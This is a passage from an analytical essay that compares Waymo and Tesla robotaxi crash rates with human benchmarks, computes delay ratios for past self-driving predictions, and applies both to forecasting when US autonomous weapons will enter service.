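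Even above the threshold, many crashes go unreported. About half of all American crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police. If the police learn of only 68 in every 100 injury crashes, the true rate for human drivers is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times as high. Researchers can make that correction, or they can count only crashes that are hard to conceal, such as those that set off an airbag. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

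Finally, the comparison has to use crashes per mile driven. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. The rate fell even though the number of crashes rose from 16 to 47, because mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million.

### Where the crash reports come from

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires these reports under its Standing General Order, issued in 2021. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Makers of Level 2 driver assistance only have to report serious crashes.

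NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. A company now has five days to report a self-driving car crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or left a vehicle needing a tow. It reports lesser crashes monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the self-driving car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. Many minor crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi no longer have to be reported, so crash counts from before and after the change are not comparable.

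According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. They can also ask the agency to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location, separating driverless from supervised driving. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and leaves its requirements unchanged. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for mileage.

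### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because a company and its contractor would both report the same event. Removing these left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 in which a person was driving, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred, and two more with unusable descriptions. That left 736 crashes involving several companies.

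For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag went off, but generally not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. When two of the three agreed, they used that answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes police-reportable and 79 possibly so, and included both groups, which made up 22 per cent of the total. Waymo accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation.

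For the human benchmark, they took 901,525 vehicles in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same four urban areas, leaving out freeways.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Police-reportable crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
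| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 4 per cent higher. The small size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco probably has more to do with the benchmark. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, but the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, where the streets are less crowded.

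The obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge severity from short descriptions that the companies wrote. But the result would hold even if they had misjudged many crashes. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 203 police-reportable crashes. For Waymo's cars to be no better than people, 203 of their 372 reported crashes would have to be police-reportable, and the researchers judged that only 64 were. Counting only the 25 clear cases would put Waymo's rate 88 per cent below the human rate. The researchers also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. Such signs appeared in 68 per cent of the clear cases, 42 per cent of the possible ones and 16 per cent of those they rejected.

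Waymo's advantage varied by type of crash. Its cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers did and 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, but that figure is based on only three crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes, which means little, since human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

Some of the reduction in injuries is because Waymo's cars were empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, although nobody has the mileage by speed limit to confirm it.

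### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it as new crash reports appear. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, more than five times the distance in the insurers' study. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three compared with 58 at the human rate. They also had 82 per cent fewer airbag deployments. In Austin, where the cars had by then driven 21 million miles, they had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, so the insurers' unfavourable result there was probably due to chance.

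The insurers' 81 per cent and Waymo's 82 per cent are based on very different crash rates, so they do not clearly confirm each other. The insurers put injury crashes at 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleged an injury, so its figure for its own cars is higher. It also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes.

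In Phoenix and Los Angeles, that correction explains nearly all of the gap between the two human benchmarks. It explains much less in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the insurers' is 1.27. Most of that difference must come from which streets each benchmark covers. Waymo has good reason to weight its benchmark toward the busy streets where its cars drive, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on how well the weighting works.

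A deliberately harsh test of Waymo's record applies the insurers' rates for human drivers, with no correction for unreported crashes, to Waymo's mileage up to June 2026. At those rates, people would have had about 373 injury crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin combined, compared with roughly 175 for Waymo. With this benchmark, the reduction in injury crashes falls considerably, from 82 per cent to 53 per cent, but Waymo's cars still have far fewer than human drivers would.

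Both comparisons use a human benchmark that averages everybody on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car can beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its software with a model of such a driver in simulated emergencies, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive.

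Neither benchmark includes freeways, where 22 per cent of the human crashes in the insurers' data occurred. None of the cities gets much snow. The human mileage data do not distinguish day from night, so neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. Both also rely on Waymo to report how far its cars have driven. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, which makes errors in the rest of the calculation easier to catch.

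### Cummings's crash categories

A crash rate doesn't show why the cars crash. To find out, a forecaster can return to the four groups into which Cummings sorted California's 2023 crashes using the federal reports.

| Category | Share of crashes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes for something that is not there, and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The software fails to predict another road user, such as a lorry backing up |
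| Missed detections | 10% | The car hits something it failed to recognise, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning errors | 7% | The car sees the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for instance around a cyclist |

The largest category has the weakest support, because Cummings infers it from the share of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and that share rises when other kinds of crash become rarer. In Waymo's injury data, rear-end collisions made up about 48 per cent of its cars' crashes, compared with about 17 per cent of those expected for human drivers. Yet Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected. Their share almost tripled because Waymo avoided nearly all the expected crashes at junctions.

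The insurers found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40 per cent less often per mile than into the back of cars with human drivers. The estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error just includes no difference. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cars constantly surprise the people behind them. In 58 per cent of the 736 crashes in the study, the self-driving car was stationary just before the impact. Some of those cars may have braked for no reason moments earlier, but many were presumably waiting in traffic.

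False detections do happen. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system for braking suddenly with nothing in the way, and Cummings notes that shadows or a low sun may be the cause. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is also smaller in crashes where its car is hit from behind than in crashes overall, so hesitant braking may contribute to those crashes. Cummings's sample also included Cruise, whose cars may have braked less sensibly. But the evidence does not support attributing half of all crashes to false detections, or applying that proportion to a weapon.

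The second category is more reliable because the reports usually describe what the other road user did. This category includes the accident that ended Cruise's driverless service in 2023, which began when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. Predicting other people is also the part of the task that an enemy can deliberately make harder.

### Only one company publishes its miles

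The insurers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The other 70 police-reportable crashes in their sample involved companies that publish little or nothing about their mileage. Cruise's driverless cars, for example, had 32 such crashes in San Francisco. To match the human crash rate there, they would have needed to cover about 13 million driverless miles, and the insurers could not tell whether they had.

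The missing companies are likely to have worse records, because companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage. The worst performers also tend to leave the industry. Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after a serious crash in 2023. A forecaster who cites "the safety record of self-driving cars" is in practice citing the record of the most successful company, in the cities where it chose to operate.

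Tesla's robotaxis show how hard it is to judge other companies' safety records. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor aboard, and had reported 14 crashes after about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The number of miles driven is only a rough estimate. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, extrapolated from a one-off Tesla filing of about 500,000 miles up to November 2025 to reach 800,000 by mid-January. Fortune (2026) also used 800,000 miles but put the November figure at 700,000, and reported that Tesla's cars crashed between four and eight times as often as human drivers.

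The higher of those two figures skips most of the steps of a fair comparison. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is 17.5 per million, and the verdict depends on what that is set against:

| Human benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Tesla's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| One crash per 500,000 miles, as in Fortune | 2.0 | 8.8 times as high |
| Crashed vehicles, whole country | 3.3 | 5.3 times as high |
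| Crashed vehicles, Austin without freeways | 3.48 | 5.0 times as high |
| The same, if 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable | 3.48 | 1.1 times as high |

The last row probably understates Tesla's crash rate. The 22 per cent comes from the years when companies had to report every scrape, and a larger share of reported crashes should qualify under the narrower rules. Tesla's cars also had safety monitors, who may have prevented some crashes. The true rate could lie anywhere between the last two rows, and the rate for the software without monitors could be higher than both.

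For most of a year, outsiders could not check how serious the crashes were, because Tesla, alone among the companies, withheld every description until the spring of 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists every crash up to March, and many were minor or not the car's fault. Drivers ran into the back of Teslas stopped at lights and stop signs, and a pedicab clipped a mirror. By Tesla's account, none of the rear-end collisions involved sudden braking for an imaginary obstacle. But Tesla's software also steered cars into a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electricity pole, because it failed to detect them or misjudged the distance.

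In two cases, a remote worker took control of a stopped car and drove it into a fence or a construction barrier. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, counted five such crashes by September but found no case of a remote worker driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. These crashes are failures of the human backup, and they can happen only in a service that depends on one.

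Tesla began removing the safety monitors in January 2026. Motorhead reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, or about 12 per million. Human drivers in Austin would have had about seven police-reportable crashes over that distance. Tesla's driverless cars therefore have a worse crash rate than average drivers only if more than seven of the 24 crashes would pass the insurers' test. The total alone is not enough to support the blog post's title.

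Tesla's own account is no more useful. In July 2026 its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal data contain three driverless crashes in each of May, June and July, so the claim depends on what Tesla counts as "notable".

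The two mileage figures also cast doubt on Motorhead's claim that the robotaxis are getting worse. Crashes rose to nine in August and six in September. But if both figures are right, the cars had nine crashes in roughly their first 400,000 driverless miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell by about half. Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its service opened, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but without the miles driven, we can't tell whether that is a good result or a terrible one.

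### What a weapons forecaster can use

Waymo's record shows that learned perception and planning can outperform average people at a dangerous task among strangers when the developer chooses the conditions. The margin holds even against the strictest reasonable benchmark, which gives forecasters reason not to treat reliable autonomy as impossible in principle. The closest military equivalent would be a weapon restricted to a defined area and a short list of target types. Even then, its opponents would be trying to defeat it, whereas most people on the road are trying to avoid a crash.

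The milestone for this forecast is the first US weapon of its kind in service in numbers. One successful programme is enough to reach it, so the leading self-driving company's record is a sensible guide. That record is a poor guide to whether a particular programme will succeed, because Uber and Cruise were also serious contenders before their programmes ended.

The two largest crash categories were discovered only on real streets, which suggests that some of a weapon's failures may also appear only after it enters service. New failures can keep appearing even after long use. In December 2025, after well over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had to recall its whole fleet because the cars kept driving past stopped school buses, which are common and easy to see. Cummings concludes that simulation cannot replace physical testing, because developers may never find a failure they did not think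 to simulate.

The armed forces will therefore probably first field the weapon some time before it is dependable, and they may respond to early failures by restricting where they use it. Forecasters can follow that process only if they learn how often the weapon searched for targets and attacked, as well as how often it went wrong. A count of wrongful engagements alone would be as hard to interpret as the Cybercab's eight crashes.

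## Measuring how late the self-driving predictions were

The robotaxis in the insurers' study entered service later than most companies had promised. To apply that delay to autonomous weapons, a forecaster has to measure it the same way for every prediction, including those that still have not come true.

### The published predictions

People were predicting self-driving cars long before any existed. General Motors displayed a vision of automated highways in 1939, and the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore said in 2016 that at every point in the previous fifty years someone had claimed "autonomous vehicles were just 20 years in our future". *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, a systematic review of such predictions by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, includes both examples. It covers predictions about passenger cars in the United States or worldwide up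 to September 2022.

The reviewers searched four databases, found 2,421 records, and read 633 in full. Of those, 100 gave a date for automated passenger cars, but most had taken it from someone else, so counting articles would have counted some people's opinions several times. The reviewers therefore traced the borrowed dates to their origins and ended up with 43 sources of original predictions, containing 67 timelines.

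Companies had made too many predictions for a systematic search, so Agrawal and colleagues gathered statements by the major American developers from news reports and press releases since 2010. They warn that this selection may be biased. Their list has 36 dated predictions. The median company prediction was for four years ahead, compared with six years in published research and government reports. For taxi and delivery services, the companies' median was 3.5 years.

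By September 2022, no predictions of mass deployment, from companies or outsiders, had come true. The reviewers count 23 of the 36 company predictions as missed, and most of the others were not yet due. They suggest that companies had a financial interest in optimism, while outsiders lacked current technical data and extrapolated from the spread of earlier inventions. The outsiders' longer-range forecasts were less wrong, but it was too early to call them accurate.

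Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, although he doesn't consider a car with remote helpers self-driving. The market-share forecasts in the review look even worse. In most of them, automated cars make up 10 to 25 per cent of all vehicles by 2030, which would be more than 25 million in the United States. Waymo had fewer than 4,000 in June 2026.

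Yet the first large driverless service also began in those years. By September 2026, Waymo was carrying the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Only counting missed deadlines treats a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that may never come true.

### The delay ratio

The delay ratio makes that distinction. It is

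(date of the event − date of the prediction) ÷ (predicted date − date of the prediction).

The ratio is more useful than the number of years late because a three-year delay is a small error in a twenty-year forecast but a large one in a forecast for next year.

Most of the predictions below come from Agrawal and colleagues. The quotation from Lyft's co-founder comes from *Hindsight 2021* (2021), a blog post by Pushing Pixels, and the estimate for trucks comes from Government Executive's *The Near Future of Military Autonomy Isn’t Robotanks, It's ‘Microservices’*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described his own bet in *Self driving car bets* (2023). Quotation marks show the original wording, and the other entries follow the source's summary. Where only a year is known, the prediction is assumed to date from the middle of that year and to fall due at the end of the target year. Ratios for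 events that have not happened are calculated as of 5 December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars commercially available before 2017 | Waymo's public service in Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.8 |
| Mark Fields of Ford, 2015 | Self-driving vehicles available in pre-defined areas by 2020, not necessarily from Ford | The same service in Phoenix | 1.0 |
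| Elon Musk of Tesla, January 2016 | A driverless Tesla that can go from New York to Los Angeles, by 2018 | Not yet | Above 3.6 |
| Paul Christiano, April 2016 | "self-driving ride sharing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023" | Ten metropolitan areas, February 2026 | 1.4 |
| Lyft's co-founder, September 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" by September 2021 | Not yet | Above 2.0 |
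| General Motors' Cruise, 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in cities by 2019 | Never, because Cruise closed | Above 3.7 |
| Musk, 2017 | "True" driverless autonomy (Level 5) in two years | Not yet | Above 4.7 |
| Musk, 2019 | A driverless taxi service run by Tesla owners, by 2020 | Not yet | Above 4.9 |
| Chris Urmson of Aurora, October 2019 | Potentially thousands of automated cars on the road by 2024 | Waymo's fleet passed 2,000 between August 2025 and June 2026 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
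| Cory Clothier of Stantec, February 2022 | Driverless trucks on public roads "closer to five years" away | First commercial runs in Texas, spring 2025 | 0.6 |

Whether Ford's prediction came true depends on how it is scored. Agrawal and colleagues mark it as missed, apparently because they group it with predictions about cars for private buyers. But the prediction was for vehicles that worked in pre-defined areas, from any company, and Waymo opened such a service to the public in October 2020. Google's prediction, by contrast, has still not come true if it meant cars that people could buy, and its ratio would then be above 3.2.

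Musk has repeatedly moved his dates. He said in 2017 that Level 5 was two years away, in 2019 that Tesla's software would be "feature-complete" by the end of the year, and in 2021 that Level 5 would be ready by the end of that year. The 2021 prediction has a ratio of about 6 so far if he made it in January and about 11 if he made it in July. A ratio this sensitive to the month of the prediction is of little use, so forecasters should leave out predictions for less than about a year ahead, or report them separately in months.

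Musk's prediction of a taxi service for 2020 came partly true. Tesla has offered rides with nobody in the driver's seat or beside it since January 2026, but the company runs the cars itself instead of their owners doing so. Without the condition about owners, the ratio is 4.4. Musk's shorter-term forecasts have not become more reliable. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and by November he was promising to double a fleet of about 30.

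### Predictions that are still open

The five predictions in the table with a known ratio have a median of about 1.2, which understates how late self-driving cars have been. The other five predictions are so late that they are still open, and leaving them out makes the cars look only slightly late.

The simplest remedy is to rank all ten ratios. The known ratios run from 0.6 to 1.8, and every open ratio already exceeds 2.0, so the open ones all belong in the upper half, whatever their final values. The median is midway between the fifth ratio, which is 1.8, and the sixth, which is above 2.0, so it is at least 1.9.

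Ranking fails if an open ratio is lower than some of the known ones. In 2016 Nissan expected to have a driverless car on the market by 2025. It still doesn't have one, so the ratio is above 1.1 and could end up at 1.2 or 5. Statisticians handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It goes through the known ratios from lowest to highest and tracks the share of predictions still unfulfilled. At each known ratio, it multiplies that share by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of predictions that had lasted at least that long.

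With Nissan added to the ten, the share still unfulfilled after a ratio of 1.8 is

10/11 × 9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 ≈ 0.51.

Nissan's prediction is included in the first two steps but not in later ones, because nothing is known about it beyond 1.1 times the predicted wait. Roughly half of the predictions had therefore not come true after 1.8 times the predicted wait.

The method assumes that open predictions will turn out much like others that stayed open as long. That is false for Cruise, whose prediction can never come true now that General Motors has shut the company. Such a prediction should stay in the count at every ratio. Otherwise, the estimate would imply that every prediction eventually comes true.

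Clothier's five-year truck prediction runs until February 2027, so it is in the table only because the event came early. A fair sample must also include predictions that are not yet due and have not come true, such as General Motors' statement in 2021 that it would sell self-driving cars to individuals by 2030. Only 0.57 of that prediction's time has passed, so it drops out before the first step and leaves the result unchanged, but such cases could matter in a larger sample.

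These ten predictions are also not a random sample. Three are Musk's, and if only one of his is kept, the median falls to about 1.6. The table also over-represents people who made public promises. Christiano recalls that when he offered even odds on his bet in 2016, nearly everyone he spoke to thought he was too optimistic, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. Their scepticism was justified, but it was private, so no list of press releases would include it. The median of 1.6 to 1.9 therefore describes public predictions by companies and prominent enthusiasts, not what the best-informed people believed.

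### How the milestone changes the ratio

Christiano's bet is the most useful single case because he specified a number of cities and a date, and because he had nothing to sell. In April 2016 he gave it a 60 per cent chance of coming true. Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February 2026, which brought it to ten metropolitan markets, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). The calculation is

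(February 2026 − April 2016) ÷ (July 2023 − April 2016) = 9.9 ÷ 7.25 ≈ 1.37.

He thought the event was more likely than not by July 2023, so his median date was a little earlier, and the ratio for that date would be a little higher.

A stricter judge would date the event later. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026) reported that only a few invited people could ride in the four new cities at first. When Christiano restated the milestone in 2023, he also referred to ten of the fifty largest cities, and Orlando is too small to qualify. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A judge who counts only large cities with open access might therefore date the event to the autumn of 2026, which gives a ratio of about 1.45.

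Those disputes matter much less than the choice of ten cities. The next table keeps Christiano's dates and changes only what he might have bet on.

| What has to happen | When it happened | Ratio for a prediction made in April 2016 for July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A public driverless service in one city | October 2020 | 0.62 |
| In two cities | 2024 | 1.07 to 1.20 |
| In ten metropolitan areas | February 2026 | 1.37 |
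| In 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not yet | Above 1.47 |

With the same technology and the same deadline, the forecaster could have been almost three years early or more than three years late, depending on the milestone. A delay ratio therefore means little unless its milestone is stated, and a ratio for first launches should not be used to forecast when weapons will be in service in large numbers.

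The table also shows that the service grew unevenly. According to EVMagz, an electric-vehicle news site, it launched in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2024, and then in Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and, in January 2026, Miami. It took about four years to reach a second city and about two more to reach the next eight.

Mileage grew even faster. Waymo's cars had driven 22 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2024 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, about 12.3 times as many. If the growth was steady, the total doubled every

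24 × ln 2 ÷ ln 12.3 ≈ 6.6 months.

By March 2026, the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to an earlier post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) series. At that pace, it took five and a half weeks to drive as many miles as it had in total up to June 2024.

Total mileage overstates how much people use Waymo's cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But the state's 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026 were a record, so demand has grown too.

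Waymo's service barely spread from 2020 to 2023, and someone extrapolating from those years would have predicted that it would take decades to reach ten cities. Once the software was good enough, growth depended mainly on buying cars, mapping streets and getting permits, and Waymo had the money for all three. Deployment of an autonomous weapon could speed up in a similar way. Factories can build hundreds of small drones much faster than Waymo can equip hundreds of cars, so most of the delay is likely to come before the weapon is approved. Slow progress in trials would then be poor evidence that large-scale deployment is far off.

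### The case against a fixed discount

The evidence since about 2022 is against using a simple rule to correct the predictions, such as multiplying every predicted wait by 1.8.

Driverless trucks arrived earlier than Clothier predicted. He gave his estimate at a meeting on military autonomy, where the Army's chief roboticist was explaining why commercial sensors would not suit combat. A little over three years later, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software kept driving. The article was discussing fleets of driverless trucks, while Aurora started with very few, so Clothier may still turn out to be right about fleets.

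Christiano's later forecast was more accurate than his 2016 one. In July 2023, just after losing his bets, he gave a median of about 2.5 years, or January 2026, for service in ten of the fifty largest cities. The actual wait was about 1.05 times his estimate if the February expansion counts, and about 1.3 times if the event came in the autumn. Multiplying his estimate by 1.37 would have made it less accurate in the first case.

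Waymo has also begun to keep its promises about opening in new cities. Brooks, who is no enthusiast, noted at the start of 2026 that the company had added both cities it promised for 2025 and had promised five more for 2026. It opened in all five before the end of February, at least to invited riders. Its promises about volume may be less reliable. In February its co-chief executive said Waymo was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. California supplied about 357,000 a week in September, so the other states would need to supply nearly twice as many to reach a million.

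Cautious experts also made mistakes. In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who had studied automated transport for more than fifty years, expected trucks on rural highways and small delivery vehicles to come first. He thought urban taxis might appear on a limited basis this decade and nationwide deployment would take decades. He may still be right about nationwide deployment. But taxis moved ahead of trucks, even though city streets are the harder environment, and they have already spread further than "a limited basis" suggests.

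Brooks's forecasts from 1 January 2018 are harder to score, because most of them say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, and a delay can never prove such a forecast wrong. He predicted that it would be 2032 at the earliest before a major city had a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to get in and out. He now writes that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He does not fully accept that it meets his description, because the cars rely on remote helpers and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. If the service does count, it arrived in at most half the minimum time he had set.

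Brooks's forecasts for wider deployment were safer. He predicted deployment in ten cities no earlier than 2025 and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. In January he calculated that Waymo would have to double its number of cities in 2026 and then multiply it by five in 2027 to beat the second forecast. He considers his predictions as a whole slightly too optimistic, but that judgment also covers space travel and electric cars.

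Outside transport, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, which gives a delay ratio of about 0.06.

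Todd predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was below 0.3.

Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3. That range is about as bad as the one for cars, but the error is at most a year because the forecasts looked only six months ahead. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked a scenario of very rapid AI progress that they had helped to write. They estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.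 If progress continued at either pace, milestones would take 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted, close to the ratio for Christiano's bet.

Most of Todd's examples are tests that software can take on a computer, without needing permits or factories or putting anyone's life at risk. He also agreed with the majority that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output, and that forecast was correct. A weapon's ability to recognise targets may therefore improve faster than experts expect, while its approval and fielding run late. Christiano makes a similar distinction for cars, where he thinks outsiders underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He warns against expecting the same gap in every job, because driving depends unusually heavily on avoiding rare mistakes. Choosing targets also depends on avoiding rare mistakes, so cars are a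 better guide to when weapons will be fielded than mathematics tests are.

The discount should therefore depend on who made the prediction and when. A contractor or official who promises a new kind of weapon before anyone has fielded one is in much the same position as the car companies of 2016, and the Pentagon has missed its own targets too. For such promises, a ratio between 1.4 and 1.9 is a reasonable starting point, but there is also a real chance that the programme ends without a product. A prediction from an independent forecaster who has already allowed for delays needs little or no further correction. Once a first weapon is in service, the maker's recent record of keeping its promises will be better evidence than anything the car companies said ten years earlier.

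## Checking the estimate against military programmes

American military programmes for uncrewed machines have mostly run at least as far behind schedule as the car companies have. Ukraine is the strongest counterexample. Its forces were using software-guided attack drones within about two years of Russia's full-scale invasion, although a person still chooses what those drones attack.

### The law of 2000 and the robot races

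In October 2000 Congress set the US armed forces a goal of making one third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, unmanned by 2010 and one third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Senator John Warner had proposed both figures, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts*. The law specified only "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted.

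The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, had authority from Congress to award cash prizes. It decided to offer one to speed up work on ground vehicles, and DARPA's *Congressional Mandate* cites the 2015 goal as a reason. The agency's Grand Challenge set a harder task than Congress had, because the vehicles had to drive themselves.

On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best got about 7 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and 21 of the 23 finalists went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's car won, averaging 19.1 miles per hour. DARPA (2006) reported that the teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start. The course had tunnels, sharp turns and a steep pass, but no ordinary traffic.

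The self-driving car industry grew out of these races. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. Chris Urmson, from the rival Carnegie Mellon team, later led that project and then co-founded Aurora. Army Technology calls it ironic that civilian cars have gained more from the contest than the Army has.

The best distance a driverless vehicle had covered in a race rose from 7 miles to 132 in the year and a half to late 2005. A forecaster could easily have concluded then that driverless vehicles were close, but Waymo did not open its driverless service in Phoenix for another 15 years. More than 21 years after the 2005 race, the Army still has not fielded a driverless combat vehicle in numbers. In December 2026 it was still preparing to test supply-hauling robots in the cold at a camp in Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling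 supplies in the Arctic*).

The ground goal therefore remains open. Counting from the law's signing on 30 October 2000 to the end of 2015, its delay ratio so far is

(5 December 2026 − 30 October 2000) ÷ (31 December 2015 − 30 October 2000) = 26.1 ÷ 15.2 ≈ 1.7.

This ratio is weak evidence about technology. Legislators chose the target without basing it on an engineering estimate or production plan. Armies also keep tanks for decades, so the Army could have missed the goal even if the software had worked perfectly in 2005. But Congress asked only for remote control, which is easier than autonomy, and the Army didn't come close to even that.

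The aircraft goal is later still, with a ratio above 2.5, and the services' own choices played a large part in the delay. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman describe how the Navy spent years on an uncrewed strike aircraft for its carriers, then lowered its requirements and turned it into a refuelling tanker. Many observers blamed cultural resistance, although Hicks and Sherman allow that the decision may have been wise. The Air Force now aims to have 500 uncrewed jets of a new type, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, by 2032 (DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026)).

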